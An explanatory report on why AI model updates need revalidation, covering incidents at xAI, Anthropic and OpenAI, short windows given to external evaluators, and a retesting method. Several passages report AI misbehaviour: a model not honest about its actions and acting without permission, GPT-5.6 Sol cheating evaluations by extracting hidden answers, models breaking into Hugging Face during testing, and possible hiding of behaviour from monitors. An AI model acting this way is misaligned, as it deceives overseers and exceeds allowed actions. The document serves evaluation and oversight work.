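| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, 29 December to 8 January | About 65% sexualised, or 3 million in total, including 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images, published 5 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them women |

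The figures in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) imply that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the Times's 41%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, has a higher figure partly because it also counted men and children. Its estimate for children rests on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center used an AI tool to classify the images and did not separate altered photos of real people from pictures Grok generated from a written description. The total therefore includes some images with no real victim.

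On 3 January Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's account with an admission of "lapses in safeguards" and a promise of urgent fixes. This is the chatbot's account, so the post is uncertain evidence of what xAI's managers knew. X first restricted image creation on 8 January, limiting it to users who paid for certain features. About a week later X stopped the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. When Conger and colleagues published their findings on 22 January, users could still make sexual content in private on Grok's separate app and website.

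Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day over those nine days. At that rate, it would have posted about a million in the five days between the admission and the first restriction. In the exposure formula, the number of uses is usually independent of the fault. Here it rose fourteenfold, largely because people came to the feature to misuse it. A pre-release estimate based on Grok's normal traffic would have been far too low.

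xAI did not respond to the Times's questions, so it isn't public whether the company failed to test for this misuse or tested and released the feature anyway. The misuse was foreseeable, since "nudifying" tools already existed. A tester could have checked for it in minutes by uploading a photo of a consenting adult and asking Grok to undress them.

### Faults in the machinery around Claude

A model can get worse even when its weights and instructions stay the same. In August 2025, one of three overlapping faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models sent up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers.

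On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or fragment of a word, and the configuration occasionally gave a high probability to fragments that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain Thai characters, or a program an obvious error. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

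The remaining fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the system sometimes discarded the most likely next word, and added a workaround. They rewrote the code on 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic's account gives both dates) and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words quickly. Anthropic reversed the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing complaints about Opus that fitted the same bug.

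#### Why detection took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. Its usual benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and initial release to a small group had all missed the faults. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer affected by a fault can still get a full score.

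The fault was also hard to detect with benchmarks. Even if all of the 0.8% of requests misrouted at first had produced wrong answers, a benchmark score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions that a model usually gets 80% right, chance alone commonly moves the score by more than that.

The faults also made one another harder to identify, because each caused different symptoms on different platforms and the complaints seemed to have no common cause. The fault in the word-finding shortcut, a compiler bug, was especially hard to reproduce. The same question could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not connect them with that day's change to how traffic was distributed, because the change looked routine.

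On 12 September, Anthropic wrote in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed mitigations for every cause and saw no ongoing issues. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, while the routing fix was still reaching customers who used Claude through Amazon. Any of those customers who relied on the log would have stopped looking for the fault too early.

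Anthropic responded by adding a test for unexpected characters, building evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promising to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

### Further cases from 2026

Claude Code had similar problems in March 2026. As in 2025, Anthropic struggled to separate early complaints from ordinary variation, and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the reported problems. This time the faults were in the assistant, while the underlying service worked normally, so continuous tests of that service alone would have missed them.

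The bug that made the assistant forget its earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic's staff did not notice it in their own use. An unrelated experiment running at the time hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

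Another change from the same period involved no bug. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking Claude Code did before answering, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April, after 34 days, the company reversed the change. The tests could not show whether customers would accept the loss in quality, which is part of validating a product for its intended use.

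#### A habit that outlasted several versions

One harmless fault in OpenAI's models is unusually well documented. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed the model mentioning goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in their check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The increase did not seem alarming, and the company did not trace the cause.

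The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI found that the reward signal used to train this personality tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. The training applied only to the Nerdy setting, but mentions of goblins also rose without it, in nearly the same proportion. OpenAI had then trained the model on some of its own answers, which could reinforce the habit.

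OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, about four months after it had first measured the increase. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which also acquired the habit. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress it. This is a small example of review debt. The goblins were harmless, and it was reasonable to give them low priority. But the same process could carry a dangerous habit from one version to the next, and a rare habit would be harder to spot than this one.

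### Harm from the change itself

An update can also hurt people when the new version works as its developer intended. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied this using Reddit posts about two chatbots. One was Replika, an AI companion app whose maker abruptly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023 after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The other was ChatGPT, where OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Users reportedly found GPT-5 colder and less sycophantic than the model it replaced.

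The researchers collected 54,861 posts and compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. They classified each post by its overall sentiment and main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

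Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. The mental health posts contained terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope".

These percentages describe posts, so they don't show how many users suffered. Upset users may post more often, which would raise the negative share even if most users were content. The researchers analyzed only language and did not assess anyone clinically. People who write on such forums are probably more attached to the product than most users, and De Freitas expects the average user to react less strongly. Still, sentiment changed sharply after both updates, and it changed more among users of the app built for intimate relationships.

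Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from a campaign to bring back GPT-4o and found that users grieved for it much as they would for a dead friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. OpenAI temporarily made the model available again. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, describes users who tried to restore an old personality by getting around the new version's restrictions, and others who switched to another service.

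This kind of harm is hard to find with ordinary tests because it depends on the difference between two versions, and a tester who uses only the new one may find nothing wrong. This harm also makes other faults harder to fix. Making ChatGPT less sycophantic removed a danger to some users but took away something that others had come to depend on. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, and negative posts rose less than they did for Replika, but the two products differ too much to attribute the smaller rise to the advance notice.

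### Where more testing time would have helped

The judgements in the last two columns are inferences from what each company has published.

| Update | Time live | Would the same checks, run for longer, have helped? | A check that could have found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 days | Probably not | A sycophancy test |
| Grok's old instructions | 16 hours | Unknown | Comparing the live instructions with the approved ones |
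| Grok image editing | At least two weeks on X | Unknown | Asking it to undress someone in a photo |
| Claude, misrouted requests | 30 days or more | No | Continuous tests on live traffic |
| Claude, stray characters | Up to 8 days | Possibly | An automatic search for unexpected characters |
| Claude Code, forgetting | 15 days | Only with long idle periods | Resuming old sessions in the public version |
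| Claude Code, less thinking | 34 days | No | Asking users which default they preferred |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | 4 days | No | A broader set of coding tests |
| GPT-5.1, goblins | About 4 months | Unlikely | Comparing word counts between versions |

Extra testing time helps most with faults that are rare or slow to appear but obvious once they do. Claude's stray characters were one such fault, since each additional answer gave testers another chance to see one. The forgetting bug appeared only after a session had sat idle for an hour, so tests that finished in a few minutes could never have triggered it, however often engineers repeated them. Anthropic has since promised a broader set of tests, and "soak periods" in which changes that might reduce quality run for a while before wider release.

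The instruction to shorten Claude Code's answers is the clearest example of why more testing time is not enough by itself, since several weeks of testing missed a decline that broader evaluations then revealed. Longer expert testing of GPT-4o might have turned a vague unease into a specific complaint, but this would have helped only if managers had been willing to act on it. With Grok's image editing, the longer delay came after the problem was public, so more testing before release would not have shortened it.

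In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, it said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission (Pearl, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, 2026). Deception was one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for withholding the model, which had improved in other ways. Sixteen months earlier, in its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had written that it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

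## How much time evaluators get in practice

External evaluators can test an unreleased model only while its developer gives them access, often for one to three weeks. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists these periods, as published by companies and evaluators, for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. Chen researched it with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results, so any single figure is worth checking against the original document.

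For later models, the figures come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, and METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) gives the same period. That is half the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's voluntary code. Neither METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5 (2026) nor its report on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) states how long access lasted. METR (2026) published its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November but had made them on an early snapshot of the model by 23 September.

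| Model | Date | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Not stated; recruiting began about seven months before release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | About two and a half months before release (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
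| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
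| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | METR | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
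| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | METR | Observations dated 23 September |

### Access time and working time

Nobody published how long external testing lasted for many other models, and it may have been longer or shorter. The published figures also use different units. SecureBio's eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, included a weekend, so at most six were working days. OpenAI's figure of 15 days for o3 matches METR's three weeks if OpenAI was counting working days, but its wording is ambiguous.

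Evaluators may spend only part of their access period testing a model. CAISI had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before the release and spent three weeks on the evaluation. These figures don't measure how long it takes to check a model.

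Results are more useful if the developer has time to act on them. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and finished testing o1-preview three days before release. OpenAI probably had even less time with GPT-4.5. METR had access for seven days, according to the system card, and that access began a week before release, according to a copy of METR's page kept by Longterm Wiki. OpenAI could still have included a finding from the last day in the published documents, but it would have had to postpone the launch to do much about it.

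The public may wait longer for an evaluator's report than the developer does. METR published its report on GPT-5 on the day the model was released, but published its report on GPT-4o 12 weeks after launch, according to the list of past reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### Reports of shorter testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while some of the people testing o3 had only days. Others had longer, including METR, which had three weeks.

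The complaint was also about how thorough the tests were. OpenAI had committed to testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. These tests require custom data and further training of the model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises the newspaper's report, reports that the company had run them only on older and less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that developers later changed. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

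Published access times vary, with no steady decline. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 and ten business days with each of two Claude models in September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 but only three working days with Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. Because so many access periods are unpublished, it is unclear from these figures whether evaluators are getting less time overall.

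Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) quotes testers who say they now get far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers may also have to share one connection to the model that accepts a limited number of requests, so they soon reach the limit and can't run large evaluations in the days they have.

The cap on daily use can matter as much as the number of days of access. Suppose an evaluator wants the model to attempt each of 100 tasks ten times, and the evaluator's share of the connection allows 200 attempts a day. One full run takes five days. If the evaluator then finds that a broken tool made the model fail, repeating the run takes another five days, so eight days of access would not be enough to finish both runs.

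Testing has also become more expensive. Newer models get high scores on many existing security tests, so evaluators need harder ones, which use more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the information for a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

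### Why developers keep access short

Competition is one reason evaluators get little time. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Waiting for the result of a month-long evaluation can delay a launch by a month.

OpenAI instead said that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation shortens tests that already exist, but it helps less when an evaluator must first work out what to test.

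*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes further drawbacks of giving evaluators access. The developer's staff have to set up secure access and oversee the evaluators, and the people who know how to do this may be busy with the release. Evaluators who can see a model's internal workings could leak trade secrets or ways around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these problems by appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, following a standard procedure instead of negotiating every time, and giving evaluators accounts that expire automatically.

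If evaluators start a month before release, the model may still be changing, and the version they test may differ from the one customers get. If the developer waits until the final version is ready to give them access, it must either delay the launch or leave them only a few days for testing. Evaluators could do their slow work on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final version, but the early results hold only if the later changes were small.

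Evaluators are in a weak position to demand more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He attributes short testing windows and limited access to that dependence. METR takes no payment for this work, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

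### What evaluators can do with more time

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They use existing tests, such as public benchmarks and known ways to get around safeguards. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons.

Debugging matters because a faulty test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Many evaluations run the model inside software that gives it tools and returns the result of each step. If that software mishandles a new model's answers, the model may fail tasks it could have completed. Evaluators need time to read the records of failed attempts, find the error and run the test again. Otherwise, they may report that the model lacks the ability.

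Charnock and colleagues call such a missed danger a false negative, and reducing false negatives is their main argument for longer access. More time also reduces false positives, in which evaluators overestimate a danger, because they can repeat a surprising result before reporting it. This gives developers their own reason to allow more time, since a false alarm could delay a product needlessly. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving similar teams one week and four weeks with the same model, so nobody knows how many more dangers the longer evaluation would find. Charnock and colleagues assume that the team stays the same size, so a longer window means more hours of expert work.

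Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden aims, had limited time to test Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter than those dates suggest. It concluded that it would need new experiments that would take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. That decision is not evidence that the model was safe or unsafe. It left a question open at release, and a reader who saw only that Apollo had received access might have assumed that Apollo had answered it.

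In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, so the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

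#### Where more time is not enough

METR had trouble evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol for another reason. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. This made it hard to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, because running the same ones for another month would have produced more cheating to classify.

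METR also warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from the developer's monitoring. It thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Evaluators who work inside the company, as METR and others have begun to do, can get closer to that level of access.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, questions whether the weeks before release are the right time to test, arguing that a capable, misaligned model could do harm earlier, during training or internal tests. Axios published his remarks a week after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

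### The slower clock of published research

Academic researchers usually test models that are already on sale, so a developer's launch date doesn't cut their work short. But by the time they publish, the model has often been replaced. Two large studies measured this delay. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined medical papers, and *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined comparisons of language models in many fields. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) is a small audit of 40 hand-picked records. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the gap in capability instead of time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

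| Study | Definition of lag | Papers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Quarters from the release of the newest model family a paper names to its publication | 5,775 | Mean rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in spring 2026 |
| Gabashvili | Days from the release of the newest model tested to online publication | 1,845 | Median of 474 days |
| *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* | Age of the newest model named when the record appears | 40 | Median of 281 days |
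| Gringras and Salahshoor | Points between the models tested and the best public model at the time of testing | 12,668 | Median of 10.45 points, growing by 4.07 a year |

In the medical papers, the average lag grew from about four months to about 18 months. Researchers moved to newer models, but too slowly to keep up. If they had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the lag would have reached about 33 months (10.92 quarters).

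Peer review accounts for only part of the delay. Among journal articles whose history Gabashvili could trace, the newest model covered was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. About four fifths of the articles published after a successor's release had also been submitted after it. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, covered models with a median age of 218 days, compared with 504.5 days for journal articles. That is still long enough for a developer to release several versions.

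A recent date on a paper is weak evidence that it covers a recent model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* found three preprints posted on 15 July 2026 whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Only 7 of the paper's 40 records identified the model down to a dated version.

The figure from Gringras and Salahshoor is less certain because most papers don't give the dates of their tests, so the study had to estimate many of them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Researchers who report dates may also be more careful in other ways, including their choice of model.

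#### Why trials test old models

Randomised trials give some of the strongest evidence about whether a medical tool helps patients, because they assign it at random. They also tested the oldest models. The median trial evaluated a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues found little evidence that trials lag because they take a long time. Among papers on model families still in development, trials lagged no more than other kinds of study. The difference came from the choice of model. About 62% of trials tested a family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. The researchers conclude that trials could be more current if their designers chose the newest model when registering the trial, or planned from the start to replace the model during it.

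That conclusion rests on only 22 trials of model families still in development. The study's method of measuring lag may also have contributed to it, because it appears to treat a paper that names a model family as having used that family's recent releases. A trial that used an early version of GPT-4 could therefore look more current than it was. This is hard to check because half of the trials did not specify a version.

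### Whether an old result still applies

An old result may still hold after an update. Gabashvili notes that a newer model may be no better at the task in question, and Gringras and Salahshoor do not know how many of the findings they examined would change with a newer model. But nobody can tell from the old trial alone whether a result still holds. A newer model may diagnose more accurately but give advice when it should send someone to a doctor, and a trial of the older model would not reveal either change.

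Medical trials often measure how well a doctor works with a model, and this can get worse even when the model improves. In a hypothetical example, the old model is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors catch 80% of its mistakes, so 2% of patients get a wrong answer. The new model is wrong in 5% of cases, but its mistakes are more convincing and doctors catch only half of them, so 2.5% of patients get a wrong answer. Testing the new model by itself would therefore not be enough to show that the old trial's result still holds.

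Researchers can reuse some of their old work by giving the new model the same cases and comparing its answers with the old ones, provided they kept the cases and recorded the settings. Often the records aren't detailed enough. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of full papers on models that can reason before answering state whether reasoning was switched on.

Readers can also apply a result too widely. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the conclusions in about half of the abstracts they collected are about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. When a hospital reads that AI fails at diagnosis, the study may have tested a small, cheap model from two years earlier. This mistake is more dangerous when the old result was good and the hospital takes it as approval of a later model.

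### How fast new versions arrive

Developers are replacing models faster than researchers are catching up. In Gabashvili's data, the median age of the tested model fell slightly, from 557 days in 2025 to 531 in 2026. But the share of papers that appeared after the tested model's successor was released rose from 69% in 2023 to 92% in 2025 and 97% in 2026.

The best recent evidence on how fast models are improving inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

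The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

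This measures capability, not how often Anthropic releases a model. But faster progress makes validation harder whether the company releases bigger updates or more frequent ones. If Anthropic releases new versions at the same intervals, each one differs more from the last, and evaluators with ten business days have more to examine. If it keeps the amount of change in each version the same, it releases versions twice as often, and a review that used to finish before the next release no longer does.

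METR's work in 2026 shows how little time there is between versions. Its summaries on Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 appeared on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November, with gaps of 12 and 10 weeks. The assessment of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 during that time.

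A slow review can still correct a developer's own risk assessment. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report described, when Anthropic's customers had been using Opus 5.5 for six weeks.

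## Deciding which updates must be tested again

Evaluators have little time even for new models, and developers change prompts, filters and tools far more often than they release models. Nobody can repeat every test after every change, so someone has to decide which earlier results still hold. The steps are to describe the change, list the earlier claims that depended on what changed, choose between targeted and full retesting, and record the reason.

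### The four steps

A good description of an update lists the exact versions before and after it and every part that differs. Release notes often mention only the part the developer meant to change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a policy research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds changes in human oversight to the usual list of models, tools and safeguards. If a clinic stops having a nurse read a chatbot's urgent messages, the software is the same, but results from any test that relied on the nurse to catch mistakes no longer apply. Changes to servers or supporting software should also be included. Bradley notes in *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* that companies often miss these because the IT department makes them and the model's developers may not hear about them.

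The developer lists each claim that earlier tests supported, such as "the chatbot gives correct doses", along with the evidence for it and the parts of the system that the evidence depended on. When one of those parts changes, the claim needs to be tested again. The best time to make the list is during the first validation, while the testers still remember what they assumed.

Bradley suggests sorting updates into three tiers. A minor change needs only a written note, a moderate one needs a focused check against the original pass marks, and a major one needs partial or full revalidation. Retraining a model on fresh data of the same kind usually needs the focused check. Retraining it on a new group of patients needs more, because the original pass marks may no longer suit the task. If the developer retrained the model because its performance had slipped, Bradley would always require a written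 assessment, since the slip means that conditions have changed in ways the first validation did not account for.

Bradley judges the size of an update by how much the system's behaviour changes, regardless of how much code or data is new. This is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody knows how much the behaviour has changed until someone tests it. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by telling small medical AI companies to recheck every earlier measure after any change to a model, however simple it looks.

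A developer can combine the two approaches by separating quick tests from slow ones. Automated tests that run overnight can cover every claim after every change. The developer then has to choose between targeted and full retesting mainly for slow work, such as expert red-teaming or a review by doctors, and can use the automated results to help decide. Neither source has data on how often its method misses faults. Bradley's article is a trade guide, and Nemteanu and colleagues had not yet piloted their framework when they published it.

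The last step is to record what changed, which claims the developer retested, why it didn't retest the others, who decided and when. Bradley would have technical staff describe the change and quality staff choose the tier, which keeps the decision away from the people who most want to release the update. A change that needs no retesting still needs a record, and inspectors of regulated laboratories can treat a missing one as a failing. If a decision turns out to be wrong, the team can use the record to find the assumption that failed and look for other decisions that relied on it.

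### Three updates to one chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. The chatbot has a system prompt, a safety filter and a database of official leaflets. The table shows which earlier claims about the chatbot need testing again after each of three updates.

| Earlier claim | Reworded prompt | Retrained filter | Replaced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives correct doses and warnings | Retest | Stands for answers the filter lets through | Retest |
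| It refuses to help with a deliberate overdose | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| It passes emergencies to a pharmacist | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| It answers ordinary questions without blocking them | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| It answers within five seconds | Quick check | Retest | Retest |
| It can't open another customer's records | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| The database matches the official leaflets | Stands | Stands | Stands |

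The pharmacy doesn't need to retest the claim about customers' records after any of the three updates, because ordinary access controls enforce it however the model behaves. If the pharmacy had relied on an instruction telling the model not to look at the records, it would have needed to retest the claim after every update except the filter change.

#### The reworded prompt

The new prompt includes an instruction to keep answers under 100 words, so it could affect any answer. A shorter answer might give the right dose but leave out the warning for people with kidney disease, and it would still pass a test that scored only the dose. Anthropic's instruction to shorten Claude Code's answers had a similar side effect on its coding.

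Targeted retesting is reasonable here. The developer reruns all the automated tests and asks a pharmacist to compare old and new answers to questions where a warning matters. It should also decide beforehand which results would require a full retest. For example, if warnings are missing for several unrelated medicines, the update has affected too much for a targeted check.

#### The retrained filter

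The filter may now let through more dangerous requests or block more legitimate ones. A parent who asks what to do after a child has swallowed ten tablets uses many of the same words as someone planning an overdose, so the developer needs to test the filter with both kinds of request. The developer also needs to run emergency requests through the whole system, because if the filter blocks the parent's message, the chatbot cannot pass it to a pharmacist.

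The model's weights have not changed, so an earlier test of the doses it gives without the filter still holds. But some claims about the whole system depended on the old filter to catch the model's failures. Suppose the model refuses 95% of requests for help with an overdose, and the old filter blocked 90% of the dangerous answers to the rest. Then 0.5% of all such requests succeeded. If the new filter blocks only 70%, 1.5% succeed, three times as many as before.

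#### The replaced model

If the chatbot gets a new model, the developer needs to retest every claim about the chatbot's behaviour. The developer can keep the test questions, the pass marks and the evidence about parts outside the model, but may also need to add claims. For example, if the new model can use tools reliably and the old one could not, the developer now needs to show that the chatbot will never place an order without asking.

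### Counting changed outcomes

One cheap automated check is to give both versions the same requests and count how often they do different things. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a behavioural drift statistic for this purpose:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the types of outcome the old and new versions produce for it, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that the two types differ. A tester estimates D as the share of test requests whose type of outcome changed. If 60 of 2,000 requests changed, the estimate is 3%.

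A drift of 3% is neither good nor bad in itself, since some of the changes may be improvements. The statistic's main use is to pick out the 60 requests that someone should inspect. Suppose the pharmacy's developer finds these changes after rewording the prompt:

| Old version | New version | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Refused | 28 |
| Refused | Answered | 22 |
| Passed to a pharmacist | Answered | 7 |
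| Answered | Passed to a pharmacist | 3 |

If the old version refused 200 of the 2,000 requests, the new one refuses 206, so the refusal rate rises only from 10% to 10.3%. But the chatbot now answers 22 requests that it used to refuse, and it handles seven by itself that used to reach a pharmacist. A developer who compared only the refusal rates would miss these 29 requests, which are the ones to read first.

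The formula treats each version as if it always produced the same outcome for the same request, but many chatbots vary from one attempt to the next. A tester can measure this variation by running the old version twice on the same requests. If the outcomes differ on 2% of them, much of the 3% may be ordinary variation. The tester can then repeat the 60 requests several times on each version to find the changes that persist.

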